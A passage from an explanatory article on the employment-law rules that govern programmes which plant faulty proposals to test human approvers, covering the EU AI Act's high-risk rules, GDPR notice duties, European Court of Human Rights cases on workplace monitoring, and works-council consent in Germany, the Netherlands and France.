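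An AI system that uses the scores to assign reviews could also be classed as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour. For example, a system that sends difficult proposals only to people with high catch rates could qualify.

Once the rules apply, an employer would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and appoint someone to oversee it. That person would be prone to miss a wrong score among hundreds of mostly correct ones, just as approvers are prone to miss a faulty proposal. The employer could avoid much of this by having two people score the unclear responses by hand.

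### Data protection and works councils

A record that a named engineer missed a planted proposal is personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply. Both are already in force, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Employers can rarely rely on consent as the legal basis for keeping such records, because employees aren't free enough to refuse. They more often rely on a legitimate interest, such as keeping a service running, which they must weigh against the effect on staff. It is still worth asking approvers to agree to a programme, even though their agreement doesn't make it lawful.

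Employers must tell staff what they record, why, who sees it and how long they keep it. They don't normally have to announce each test, so a general notice can satisfy the law. They should also assess the risks before they start, and must do so formally if the risks are likely to be high. Approvers can generally ask for a copy of their own results. A company that collects the results to improve its approval screen can't simply reuse them in a redundancy round. If software automatically suspends approvers who score below a certain level, the rules on fully automated decisions may protect them.

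Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights support giving notice. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an engineer's messages and dismissed him for private use of his work account. The court ruled that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted a supermarket's hidden filming of its cashiers, but the supermarket had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft. A company running routine tests of attention has no such suspicion. Planted proposals are less intrusive than reading private messages, but an entirely secret programme would still be hard to justify.

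In several EU countries, employers must also consult staff representatives or get their consent. A *works council* is a body elected by a company's employees to represent them. In Germany, it has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer intends another use. If the two sides can't agree on a seeding programme, a conciliation board decides. Dutch employers also need their works council's consent for systems that monitor staff, while French employers must inform and consult their staff committee first.

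A German company could put the terms of its notice to approvers into a written agreement with the works council. The agreement would legally bind the employer, so a new manager couldn't quietly start using the scores for discipline.
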